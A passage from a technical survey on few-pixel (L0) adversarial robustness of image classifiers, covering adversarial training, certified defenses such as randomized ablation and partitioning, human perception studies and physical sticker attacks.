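A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + L‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4M,

where A, L and M are constants that depend on how smooth the network is. The middle term needn't shrink as the two settings get closer, because a tiny adjustment to the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one. The direction of training then changes abruptly.

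For few-pixel training, this term can be very large. Two changes to separate sets of 120 colour pixels can be √720 ≈ 26.8 apart in L2 distance. With the usual training radii, the largest L2 distance between two changes is 1 for L2 training, 3.5 for L-infinity training and 6.9 for L1 training.

This doesn't fully explain the difficulty, though. Two one-pixel changes are at most √6 ≈ 2.4 apart, which is less than the limits for L-infinity and L1, but Zhong and colleagues measured a more sharply curved loss for one-pixel training than for training with any of the other distances.

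### How sAT and sTRADES work

Zhong and Liu's method sAT is ordinary adversarial training with sparse-PGD as the attack. Their other method, sTRADES, uses a two-part loss that trains the classifier to label the unaltered image correctly and to give the altered image the same confidences as the unaltered one.

They adapted sparse-PGD for training in three ways and measured the effect of each on sTRADES at 20 pixels:

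- **A larger budget.** The training attack may change 120 pixels, six times as many as the test allows. This gave 61.7% robust accuracy, compared with 34.0% when training used the test budget. A tenfold budget was too large and gave 55.5%.
- **Both versions of the attack.** Each batch uses either the projected or the unprojected version, chosen at random. Always using the same version gave 41.5% or 39.4%.
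- **More patience.** The attack draws a new set of pixels after 10 steps without a change to the set, instead of 3. With 3 steps, robust accuracy was 51.7%.

The training attack also stops as soon as it fools the network. Zhong and colleagues found that without this early stop, even 20-step sAT led to catastrophic overfitting.

### Patches show that the figures are too high

Zhong and Liu also attacked their networks with small square patches of any colours. Two 3-by-3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so every such change lies inside the L0 ball of radius 20. An attack free to choose any 20 pixels should therefore break at least as many images. It broke far fewer:

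| Network | Few-pixel attack | Robust accuracy | Patch attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | any 20 pixels | 61.7% | two 3 × 3 patches (18 pixels) | 46.7% |
| ImageNet-100, sAT | any 200 pixels | 61.2% | two 10 × 10 patches (200 pixels) | 10.0% |

The true robust accuracy of the sTRADES network at 20 pixels is therefore at most 46.7%. Even together, sparse-AutoAttack and GRS left robust accuracy at 56.3%, so they missed many of the images that patches can make the network misclassify.

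The number of possible locations to search may explain part of the gap. A CIFAR-10 image has about 400,000 pairs of positions for 3-by-3 patches, but about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels. The patch attack also takes steps a twentieth as large, which may help it follow the gradient.

Zhong and Liu interpret the patch results as a weakness against kinds of change the network did not see in training. Under L0, however, a patch is just another set of changed pixels, so a network that is safe against any 20 changed pixels must also be safe against 18 that form two squares.

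On CIFAR-10, sTRADES has an upper bound of 46.7%, so it could still be far more robust than the networks trained against other distances, which kept at most 16.9%. On ImageNet-100, sAT can keep at most 10.0%, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network.

### Faster training

In 2025 Zhong and colleagues made one-step training work by smoothing the loss. Their method, Fast-LS-L0, starts from sTRADES and adds random noise to the training images. It also uses soft labels, which spread some confidence over the wrong labels instead of giving it all to the correct one. The soft labels come from a running average of the network's earlier predictions.

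On CIFAR-10 with 20 changed pixels, mixing the losses on altered and unaltered images raised the robust accuracy of one-step sAT from 0.0% to only 2.6%, while soft labels alone raised it to 29.3%. The full method reached 63.0% after 50 minutes of training. On ImageNet-100, it reduced the training time from 325 hours to 44.

The same additions also helped the 20-step methods. They raised sTRADES from 61.7% to 65.5%, and soft labels alone raised sAT from 36.2% to 55.5%. However, the accuracy of sTRADES on unaltered images fell from 89.8% to 82.2%. Sparse-AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of the original sTRADES network by at least 15 points, so the 3.8-point gain could disappear under a better attack.

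A network that resists attacks on its training images may still fail on new ones. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves a limit on this gap in robustness for a family of two-label classifiers, for any data distribution. One of the main difficulties in the proof was that the L0 ball is not convex.

### When robustness to one distance costs robustness to another

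Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give a simple model in which no classifier can resist two kinds of change at once. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features equals yη plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

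A single weak feature says almost nothing about the label, but their sum is informative. Take d = 784, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, so that η is 0.071. One classifier uses only the strong feature and another uses only the sum of the weak ones:

| Accuracy | No attack | Every feature moves by 2η = 0.143 | One feature moves by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.3% |

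Tramèr and Boneh prove that no other classifier avoids this conflict. If one attacker can make L-infinity changes of size 2η and another can make L1 changes of size 2, any classifier's error rates against the two average at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

To see why, suppose the L-infinity attacker shifts all the weak features of an example with label +1 down by 2η. The strong feature still looks like label +1, but the weak ones now look like label −1. If the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an example with label −1, the result has the same distribution as the first altered example but the opposite label, so a classifier's chances of error on the two add up to at least 1. The same holds with the labels exchanged, and averaging the cases gives the 50%.

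The theorem is about L1, but its attacker changes only one feature, so the same argument applies to an L0 attacker who can change one feature.

The conflict depends on the sizes of the attacks. If the L-infinity attacker can move each feature by only η/2, the sum of the weak features is still right 84% of the time and still resists a one-feature change of size 2. The model also has no feature that resists both attackers, but real images may have some. Tramèr and Boneh describe distributions like this one as much simpler than real data.

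Their CIFAR-10 networks showed a milder conflict at radii of 4/255 for L-infinity and 7.8 for L1. An ordinary network had no robust accuracy against either. L-infinity training gave robust accuracy of 71.0% against L-infinity and about 19% against L1, while L1 training gave 66.2% against L1 and 53.4% against L-infinity. Training against one distance therefore helped with the other, which cannot happen in the simple model.

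They also trained a network on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image. Its accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker could choose between the distances, about 5 points below the 66.2% that would be possible if the two defenses did not conflict. An attacker who combined a smaller change of each kind reduced accuracy to 58.0%.

The conflict was stronger on MNIST. L-infinity training with radius 0.3 raised accuracy under L2 attack only from 8.5% to 11.3%. Tramèr and Boneh found that the trained network's first layer did not respond to a pixel until its value passed a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L-infinity attacker can't raise them past it. An attacker who turns a few black pixels white easily can, so this defence gives little protection against few-pixel changes. It also hides the weakness from gradient-based attacks, because the gradient is zero below the threshold.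 Networks trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 together learned the same thresholding, and the best of them kept only about 50% accuracy once the tests included attacks that don't use gradients.

Later work improved training for several distances but did not include L0. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced MSD, a training method that chooses between the distances at every step of the attack instead of running a separate attack for each. On CIFAR-10, its network scored 65.2% in a close reproduction of Tramèr and Boneh's test, compared with 61.1% for their network. The same MSD network scored 58.4% in the paper's own evaluation, so changing the test affected the score more than changing the training method.

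## Can a classifier be built so that few-pixel safety is easy to prove?

Verifiers take a trained network as it is, and they struggle at five or six changed pixels even when the network is small. Another approach is to build a new classifier around the network so that a few changed pixels can have only a limited effect on the answer. The proof is then a counting argument, and it works for a network of any size. Levine and Feizi did this with randomized ablation. Their classifier hides most of the image at random, labels what remains, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label.

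### Most copies never show the changed pixels

Each copy of a d-pixel image shows only k of its pixels, chosen at random. The base classifier, a network trained on such copies, classifies each copy, and each result counts as one vote.

Suppose an attacker changes ρ pixels. If a copy shows none of them, it looks exactly as it would have without the attack, so its vote stays the same. There are C(d, k) ways to choose the visible pixels, and C(d − ρ, k) of them avoid every changed pixel. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed pixel is therefore

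Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

In the worst case, all of those copies switch their votes, and a label's share of the vote falls by Δ. A label that starts with a share above 1/2 + Δ therefore keeps more than half the votes and still wins.

For an MNIST digit with k = 45 and ρ = 8,

C(776, 45) / C(784, 45) = (739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.622.

Δ is about 0.378, so the label needs about 88% of the votes. It needs 91% for 9 changed pixels and 98% for 11. For 12, Δ is above one half, so even a unanimous vote can't prove that the label is safe.

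This argument holds however much each pixel changes. A hidden pixel has no effect, and the proof assumes the worst possible classification of every copy that shows a changed pixel. The argument also doesn't depend on any property of the base classifier, which can be any size.

The base classifier must be able to tell a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore feed it two numbers per grey pixel, the value s and its opposite 1 − s, so black is (0, 1), white is (1, 0) and a hidden pixel is (0, 0). Filling hidden pixels with the average grey instead worked almost as well, lowering the median radius on MNIST from 8 pixels to 7.

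### Showing more pixels helps accuracy and hurts the proof

With more visible pixels, the base classifier makes fewer mistakes, but each copy is more likely to show a changed pixel. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on MNIST. Their median radius is the largest one at which at least half of all test images are correctly labelled and provably safe. The last column follows from the formula for Δ:

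| Visible pixels (k) | Accuracy | Median proven radius | Largest radius a unanimous vote can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

At k = 10, the formula would allow a proof for 52 pixels, but the copies show too few pixels for the votes to agree. At k = 100, the votes agree on most digits, and the formula limits the radius.

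CIFAR-10 is harder. With 75 of the 1,024 pixels visible, accuracy was 78.3% and the median radius was 7, whereas the same type of network reached 93.0% accuracy on whole images. The base classifier also memorized its training images, although it never saw a complete one. It correctly labelled 99.3% of the masked training images but only 74.1% of the masked test images.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used 400 photographs of 50,176 pixels each:

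| Visible pixels (k) | Accuracy | Median radius, all images | Median radius, correctly labelled images | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 16 | 17 |

When the classifier labels a photograph correctly, the votes are usually close to unanimous and the proven radius is close to the largest possible. The medians over all images are low mainly because of the photographs it misclassifies.

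### The proof rests on a sample of votes

An MNIST digit has about 4 × 10⁷³ possible copies with 45 visible pixels, so a program has to estimate the vote from a sample. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to find the leading label and another 10,000 to find a lower limit on its share of the vote with 95% confidence.

Suppose 8,900 of the 10,000 copies vote for "7". The true share is then at least about 88.5%, which proves a radius of 8. If only 8,800 do, the observed share of 88.0% still looks high enough for a radius of 8, but the lower limit is about 87.5%, so the proven radius drops to 7. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the median radii on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same.

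The confidence level applies to each image separately. At 95%, up to one certificate in 20 may rest on an overestimated share, but an overestimate doesn't mean an adversarial image exists. The guarantee applies to the exact vote over all copies, but a program that classifies an attacked image has to sample again, and it may abstain or, rarely, pick the wrong winner.

### Why noise does worse than hiding

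The standard certificate for L2 also uses a vote, but over copies with Gaussian noise added to every pixel value. As *RRISE* (2026) sets out, a label with a share p above one half is safe within an L2 radius of

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.88, the radius is 0.59. This proof does depend on the size of the change. A faint change to the image barely affects which noisy copies are likely, while turning one pixel from black to white affects it a lot.

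An L2 certificate must reach √(3r) to cover r colour pixels. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same class, we can say with 99.9% confidence that at least about 99.993% of all possible noisy copies would too, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. Five pixels need a radius of √15 ≈ 3.87, so a certificate based on this much Gaussian sampling can't cover them when σ is no larger than 1, however good the network is.

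*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses noise designed for L0. Each colour value stays the same with a fixed probability and otherwise changes to a random other value. The drawback is that the base classifier can't tell which values are genuine. Levine and Feizi calculated the effect for ImageNet-sized images, assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely. When ablation and random replacement both needed a 59.6% vote share to prove safety for one changed value, an ablated copy contained 116,168 bits of information about the original, and a noisy copy only about 50,590.

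Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 visible pixels for ablation and σ up to 1 for Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of photographs correctly labelled and provably safe:

| Changed pixels | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, converted from L2 | 22.6% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
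| Discrete noise | 33.8% | 10.4% | 7.0% |
| Ablation, original estimate | 60.2% | 59.6% | 58.6% |
| Ablation, shares of all labels estimated | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Ablation, true label stays in the top three | 74.0% | 71.2% | 69.2% |

The improvement in the fourth row comes from using the runner-up's share of the votes. The rule p > 1/2 + Δ allows for all remaining votes going to a single rival, which is unlikely with 1,000 labels. Suppose "fox" has 50% of the votes and the next label has 8%. Changing five pixels can shift each share by at most Δ = 0.096, so "fox" keeps at least 40.4% and the rival reaches at most 17.6%. The photograph is safe, though the original rule couldn't prove it. Levine and Feizi had stated this version but didn't use it because it needs reliable limits on many shares at once. Jia and colleagues used a method that estimates those limits together.

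*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) combines the two ideas by adding noise only to randomly selected pixels. In its tests, ablation gave strong certified accuracy but lower ordinary accuracy, and additive noise gave the reverse. The combination balanced the two kinds of accuracy better, especially against attackers who make large changes to a few pixels.

### A tight certificate can still be far too low

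Jia and colleagues proved that their radius is tight when the classifier returns one label, and at most one pixel short when it returns several. A tight radius is the largest that holds for every base classifier with the same vote shares. The certificate is computed only from those shares, so it has to cover the worst base classifier that could have produced them, and the actual one may be much safer.

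Lee and colleagues measured how much safer the classifier was than their certificate could prove. They used black-and-white MNIST digits, where a pixel can change in only one way and an exhaustive search is possible. The certificate proved 92.1% of the digits safe against one changed pixel, and the search showed that 95.4% were safe. For two pixels, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%.

For randomized ablation, the only available comparison is with an attack. Levine and Feizi ran the Pointwise attack, which needs no gradients, on 275 MNIST digits with k = 45. The median attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an unprotected network. The median safe radius is therefore between 8 and about 30. A better attack would probably lower the upper figure, as Sparse-RS did for the ABS classifier. The 31 may also be slightly too low for true misclassification, because the test counted abstentions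 as successful attacks.

### Fixed pieces instead of random ones

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) remove the sampling in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*. They divide the pixels into T separate sets and train one small network on each. Each pixel belongs to only one set, so changing it can alter at most one network's vote.

With 60 networks on MNIST, each network sees about 13 evenly spaced pixels. Suppose 40 networks vote for "7", 12 for "1" and 8 for other labels. Each vote that moves from "7" to "1" narrows the gap of 28 by two. After 13 changes, "7" still leads by 27 to 25. A fourteenth would create a tie, which goes to the smaller label, "1", so the proven radius is 13. This radius is certain because the program counts every vote.

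The eight votes for other labels are not used here. Hammoudeh and Lowd use them by adding a run-off, in which every network chooses between the two leading labels. An attacker must then either make a wrong label win the run-off or push the correct label out of the top two. The run-off raised the median radius from 9 to 12 on MNIST and from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST radius | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 radius | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
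|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 8 | 96.7% | 7 | 78.3% |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues' certificate | 10 | 93.1% | 10 | 64.7% |
| Partition, tuned to match ablation | 10 | 96.1% | 10 | 75.0% |
| Partition, tuned for the largest radius | 12 | 87.2% | 13 | 62.4% |

Evenly spaced pixel sets raised certified accuracy by up to 11.9 percentage points on MNIST and 15.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with random sets. Each network also sees the same positions every time, which may make its task easier to learn. The counting doesn't explain the advantage, because twelve changed pixels can alter 12 of 60 votes, or 20%, while random copies with 13 visible pixels would give a Δ of only 18%.

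Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation with 100,000 copies. Training took about ten times as long on one machine. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test the method on ImageNet.

### Counting pixels outside a box

In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) present a classifier, Box-NN, that does not use votes. It stores labelled boxes, each with a range of values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box.

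Changing one pixel changes each of these distances by at most 1. If the nearest box is 40 pixels away and the nearest box with another label is 67 away, then after 13 changes the distances are at worst 53 and 54, so the label stays the same. In general, the label is safe if the number of changed pixels is less than half the difference between the two original distances.

Pal and colleagues report a median radius of 13 on MNIST and 22 on Fashion-MNIST, where ablation reached 16. Both of their medians may be one pixel too high, because their theorem requires fewer changes than half the difference, but their formula for certified accuracy also accepts exactly half, where two boxes can tie. Box-NN certifies fewer images than some of the voting methods at small radii, and it is hard to train on more complex images.

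### What the guarantee covers, and what it costs

A certificate from ablation or partition applies only to the voting classifier, whereas a proof from a verifier such as the one by Deng and colleagues applies to the base network on its own.

If the classifier can be chosen freely, voting methods compare well with adversarial training. Hammoudeh and Lowd proved 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images safe against any 24 changed pixels, whereas the sAT network, trained on few-pixel attacks, stays correct on at most 31.9% when an attacker can change 20. On ImageNet, ablation with 500 visible pixels certifies roughly a quarter of the photographs at 63 pixels, while known attacks reduce the robustly trained XCiT network's accuracy to at most 23.4% at 50. The ImageNet comparison is approximate because the tests used different photographs. Voting methods are less accurate on unaltered images, and that ablation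 classifier got only 52.8% of them right.

These guarantees cover changed pixels anywhere in the image, which is more than a defense against a single contiguous patch needs. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) found that plain ablation gave poor results against such patches.

Sampling votes also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* estimates that Gaussian certificates for 50,000 ImageNet photographs take over 1,500 GPU-hours, with up to 100,000 copies per photograph, and trains a second network to predict the vote shares instead.

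Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled images, so that on average at most 5% of future images pass the test after an attack has changed their label. On ImageNet, this reduced the number of network evaluations per image from 2,000 to 51, but the share of images approved fell from 70.1% to 56.1%. The guarantee is an average over images, so it doesn't give a lower bound on the safe radius of any particular image. The ImageNet experiment used Gaussian noise and an L2 radius of 0.14, much less than the change from turning one pixel from black to white.

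## Does the pixel count match what people see and what can be done to real objects?

Ruan and colleagues justified L0 in 2018 partly by saying that it approximates human visual perception well, and in 2019 they added the hypothesis that it is a good proxy for physical attacks such as stickers on street signs. Experiments with people contradict the perception claim. The sticker hypothesis holds only in part, because a sticker covers a connected patch whose size in pixels depends on the camera. Both reasons also assume that changing a few pixels doesn't change the true label, but on MNIST, changing about 25 well-chosen pixels can turn one digit into another.

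### What the 349 participants saw

The perception claim is based on a study of 349 people by Papernot and colleagues. According to Ruan and colleagues, nearly all participants recognised images with less than 5.61% of the pixels changed, and 90% still did when less than 14.29% were changed. They convert these pixel percentages to 44 and 112 pixels for MNIST, and 57 and 146 pixels for CIFAR-10.

Papernot and colleagues showed people only MNIST digits. The CIFAR-10 figures are the same percentages multiplied by 1,024 pixels, so nobody measured them.

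The participants, recruited online, said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one:

| Digits shown | Recognised as digits | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Less than 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels changed | not given | 71% |

The 90% is a share of answers, not of participants. It also covers every digit below the threshold, including some with very few changed pixels, so recognition at 112 pixels may be lower. The written account gives no separate result for 5.61%, which Ruan and colleagues may have read off the accompanying graph.

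A further test varied how much each pixel's value changed. When values changed by up to 0.7, people named the digits about as well as they named the originals. When values changed by the full 1, accuracy fell to about 90%. L0 counts a pixel that changes by 0.7 the same as one that changes by 1.

### Recognising a digit and noticing a change

Papernot and colleagues concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but their questions didn't test this, since someone can read a 4 and still see the white specks covering it.

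In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 100 altered digits to 200 people and asked them to guess which wrong digit the classifier had output. The attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels. The guesses beat chance for 89% of participants and on 73% of the images, which would be very unlikely if people couldn't see the changes.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured noticing directly. Their 42 participants looked at photographs of 299 by 299 pixels and pressed a key to strengthen a change by one level at a time, on a scale of 255. They stopped when they first saw a difference from the original. These are some of the median stopping points:

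| Photograph | What changed | Pixels changed | Median level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Red value of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three values of scattered pixels | 96 | 31 |
| Panda | All three values in a central square | 10,201 | 6 |
| Panda | All three values everywhere | 89,401 | 9.5 |
| Cat | Red value of scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red value of pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 |

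The number of changed pixels stayed the same from the first key press, so if people judged by L0, they would have noticed each change immediately or never. Instead, half of them could see the change to 96 scattered pixels at about level 31, while half still saw nothing when all 89,401 pixels had changed by 9 levels.

The two cat tests are a problem for the other distances too. At any given level, both changes have the same L0, L2 and L-infinity size, yet people noticed the one around the eyes much sooner. Of the measures that Sen and colleagues compared, the L3 distance came closest to giving a constant threshold, but the threshold still varied widely. Their participants had just seen the original image, but someone checking images for tampering may never have seen it.

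*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found a similar mismatch for L-infinity. Ten participants each saw 40 images that four attacks had changed within the same L-infinity limit, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others.

Software can detect few-pixel attacks even when people can still read the image. *USAD* (2026) tested a statistical detector that flagged essentially all sparse-PGD attacks changing 10 to 100 pixels. Papernot and colleagues had already found that attacks on their digit images always increased the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. An attacker who knew about such a detector might be able to evade it.

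### The same pixel count, a different digit

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) conclude that the usual limits on L0, L2 and L-infinity distance are neither sufficient nor necessary for an image to look like the original. This means that an image within the limit can look different from the original, and one outside it can look the same.

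Two images can look the same without being close in L0 distance. A slight shift or rotation can leave a photograph looking the same while changing nearly every value. In two CIFAR-10 examples, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed. Noise has a similar effect. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example in which a noisy copy of an image is further from the original in L0 distance than an image from another class is.

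To show that the limits are not sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to name what they saw. Separate groups looked at unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, and images altered to fool people as well. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
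| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For L0, the images that fooled only the network came from Papernot and colleagues' attack, which changed about 38 pixels on average. A member of the research team edited the other images by hand, changing about 35 pixels. None of the 75 hand-edited images was identified as the original digit by a majority of viewers.

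People's tolerance in the 349-person study therefore reflects which pixels the attack changed. The attack selected pixels that mattered to the network and was not designed to draw a convincing new digit. A person with an image editor could draw one by changing fewer pixels than the attack did.

Smaller limits may still be safe. Sharif and colleagues point out that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, but attacks on networks might then fail too. The five- and six-pixel budgets that verifiers use on MNIST are far below 35 pixels. Most digits probably stay readable after such changes, but neither study tested this.

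### How many pixels is a sticker?

The 2019 hypothesis is about small modifications to an object, such as a sticker on a sign, "leaving the rest of the image unchanged". L0 suits a sticker in one important way, because a sticker covers only part of the sign but can turn white paint black, which the usual L2 and L-infinity limits rule out. A proof that holds for any u changed pixels also holds for every sticker of at most u pixels.

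The difficulty is choosing u. Suppose a square sign is 60 cm wide and has a 6 cm square sticker on it. The sticker always covers 1% of the sign, but the number of pixels depends on how large the sign appears in the photograph:

| Width of the sign in the image | Pixels covered by the sticker |
|---|---|
| 32 pixels | about 10 |
| 64 pixels | about 41 |
| 128 pixels | about 164 |
| 256 pixels | about 655 |

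Halving the distance to the sign, or doubling the camera's resolution in each direction, doubles the sign's width in the image and quadruples the number of pixels the sticker changes. Cropping the sign and shrinking it to a fixed size before classifying it removes most of this dependence. A sign classifier with 32-by-32 inputs would then receive about 10 changed pixels at any distance, or slightly more because the sticker's edges blend into neighbouring pixels.

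The rest of the image changes too. If two photographs of the same sign are taken a moment apart, most of their pixels differ slightly because of camera noise, light and movement. Their L0 distance can be close to the total number of pixels even if nobody has touched the sign. A proof for one photograph therefore guarantees almost nothing about a later photograph of the same sign.

The hypothesis makes more sense if we compare the photograph with the sticker to an imaginary one taken at the same instant without it. The verifier doesn't need the imaginary photograph, because L0 distance is the same in both directions. If it proves that changing up to u pixels of the real photograph can't change the label, and the sticker covers at most u pixels, then the sticker hasn't changed the label, although the label could still be wrong. On a detailed photograph, u would have to be in the hundreds, far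 beyond what current verifiers can manage even on digits.

### Patches and scattered pixels

Few-pixel budgets on photographs are much smaller than typical patches. Zhou and Firestone describe LaVAN, an attack that can fool a network by changing only 2% of the pixels in a patch near the border of a photograph:

| Change | Pixels | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Largest budget in FocusBranch's MNIST tests | 6 of 784 | 0.8% |
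| Common few-pixel budget on CIFAR-10 | 20 of 1,024 | 2.0% |
| Few-pixel budget on ImageNet | 50 of 50,176 | 0.1% |
| Large ablation certificate on ImageNet | 63 of 50,176 | 0.13% |
| LaVAN patch, on a 299 by 299 photograph | about 1,790 of 89,401 | 2% |

The ablation certificate covers any patch of 63 pixels, such as one measuring 7 by 9, but it can't be extended to a patch covering 2% of the image. If each copy shows 500 random pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, only about one copy in 26,000 would show none of that larger patch, so the attacker could influence almost every vote.

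A certificate designed for patches can use the fact that the changed pixels are adjacent. For example, a classifier can label a 32 by 32 image by taking a vote over 32 overlapping vertical bands. Each band is four columns wide, and the bands wrap around at the edge, so every column belongs to four of them.

A 5 by 5 sticker covers five neighbouring columns and touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. If all eight votes move from the leading label to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by 16, so a lead of 17 votes guarantees safety against a sticker of 25 pixels. But two separate pixels can also touch eight bands, and three can touch 12 and reduce the lead by 24, so the same lead guarantees an L0 safe radius of only 2. Eight pixels spaced four columns apart touch every band.

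A low safe radius therefore doesn't show that a classifier is vulnerable to stickers, because altering two distant pixels might change the label even if no sticker can.

As with the sTRADES network, a successful patch attack sets an upper limit on L0 robustness, but an attack with scattered pixels sets no such limit on patch robustness unless the pixels fit inside one patch.

Patches vary in how noticeable they are, just as scattered changes do. *IAP* (2025) asked 28 people with a background in machine learning to identify the altered image in each of 20 pairs. They succeeded 94.5% of the time with one kind of patch and 4.2% of the time with another kind optimised to be hard to see.

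### What attackers have done to real objects

Physical attacks on signs usually change areas rather than individual pixels. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes two versions of a road-sign attack, one that covers the real sign with a printed poster of an altered sign and one that adds stickers to it. Both fooled a sign classifier. The poster can change every pixel of the sign, so the L0 distance can be large.

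*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed adversarial signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches along the edges of traffic signs by printing the altered signs on A4 paper and photographing them. The attack succeeded less often from further away, where the patches would also have covered fewer pixels.

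*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) lists the conditions under which a physical change must still work: different distances and angles, different lighting, the limits of the camera and errors in printing. These are serious obstacles for a few-pixel attack. If a 60 cm sign is 32 pixels wide in the image, each pixel covers a square about 1.9 cm wide. An attacker could paint that square, but it would line up with a single pixel only from certain camera positions. From others, it would overlap up to four pixels and change each one less.

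The few-pixel attacks in the earlier sections change pixels at exact positions in a digital file, often to extreme colours, so their success doesn't show that anyone could make the same change to a real object. The L0 ball also contains colours that no printer can produce, so a proof may cover many changes that no physical attacker could make.

*Spot Evasion Attacks* (2019) comes closer to a physical few-pixel attack. It fixes the colour of the spots in advance and searches only for the best places to put them on a licence plate. This avoids having to print precise colours, but a spot that a camera can see clearly will usually cover several neighbouring pixels. According to the paper, even the most accurate digital change becomes badly distorted in physical form. Ruan and colleagues' case studies include no physical objects. A proper test of the sticker hypothesis would measure the L0 safe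 radius of several classifiers and check whether those with larger radii also resist real stickers better.

### When a larger safe radius is worse

Let h be the smallest number of pixels that must change before people would give an image a different label. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its label too, so its safe radius would be at most h − 1. If a classifier's safe radius is h or more, it must get the changed image wrong.

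In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) study invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered so that the true label changes but the classifier's answer doesn't. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show an image of a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Any classifier with a safe radius of 20 or more at that 3 must give both images the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. The extreme case is a classifier that labels every image "7", because changing pixels never changes its answer.

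The safe radius also penalises some correct answers. If an image is changed so that both people and the classifier now read it as a "5", the classifier is correct, but the definition still counts the new image as adversarial because its label differs from the original image's label.

### Changing the true digit with 25 pixels

Goodfellow reports that the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s, differs in 63 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues needed fewer changes because they edited images instead of looking for existing ones. For each of 100 test digits, their program:

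1. rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, and picked the closest match,
2. marked the pixels where the two images differed by more than half the brightness range,
3. grouped those pixels into clusters and tried changing different combinations of clusters,
4. used a generative model, trained to judge how plausible a digit looks, to choose the most convincing result.

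For example, the program can turn an 8 into a 3 by changing only the cluster that matters. Steps 2 to 4 halved the number of changed pixels on average.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. For 55 of the 100 altered digits, at least 70% of the viewers chose the same new label. These successful alterations changed 25.9 pixels on average, with a median of 25, or about 3% of the image. Tramèr and colleagues also report that people kept the original label for 34 digits and reached no consensus on 18. The three counts add up to 107, so at least one is wrong, but the 55 matches their table of success rates.

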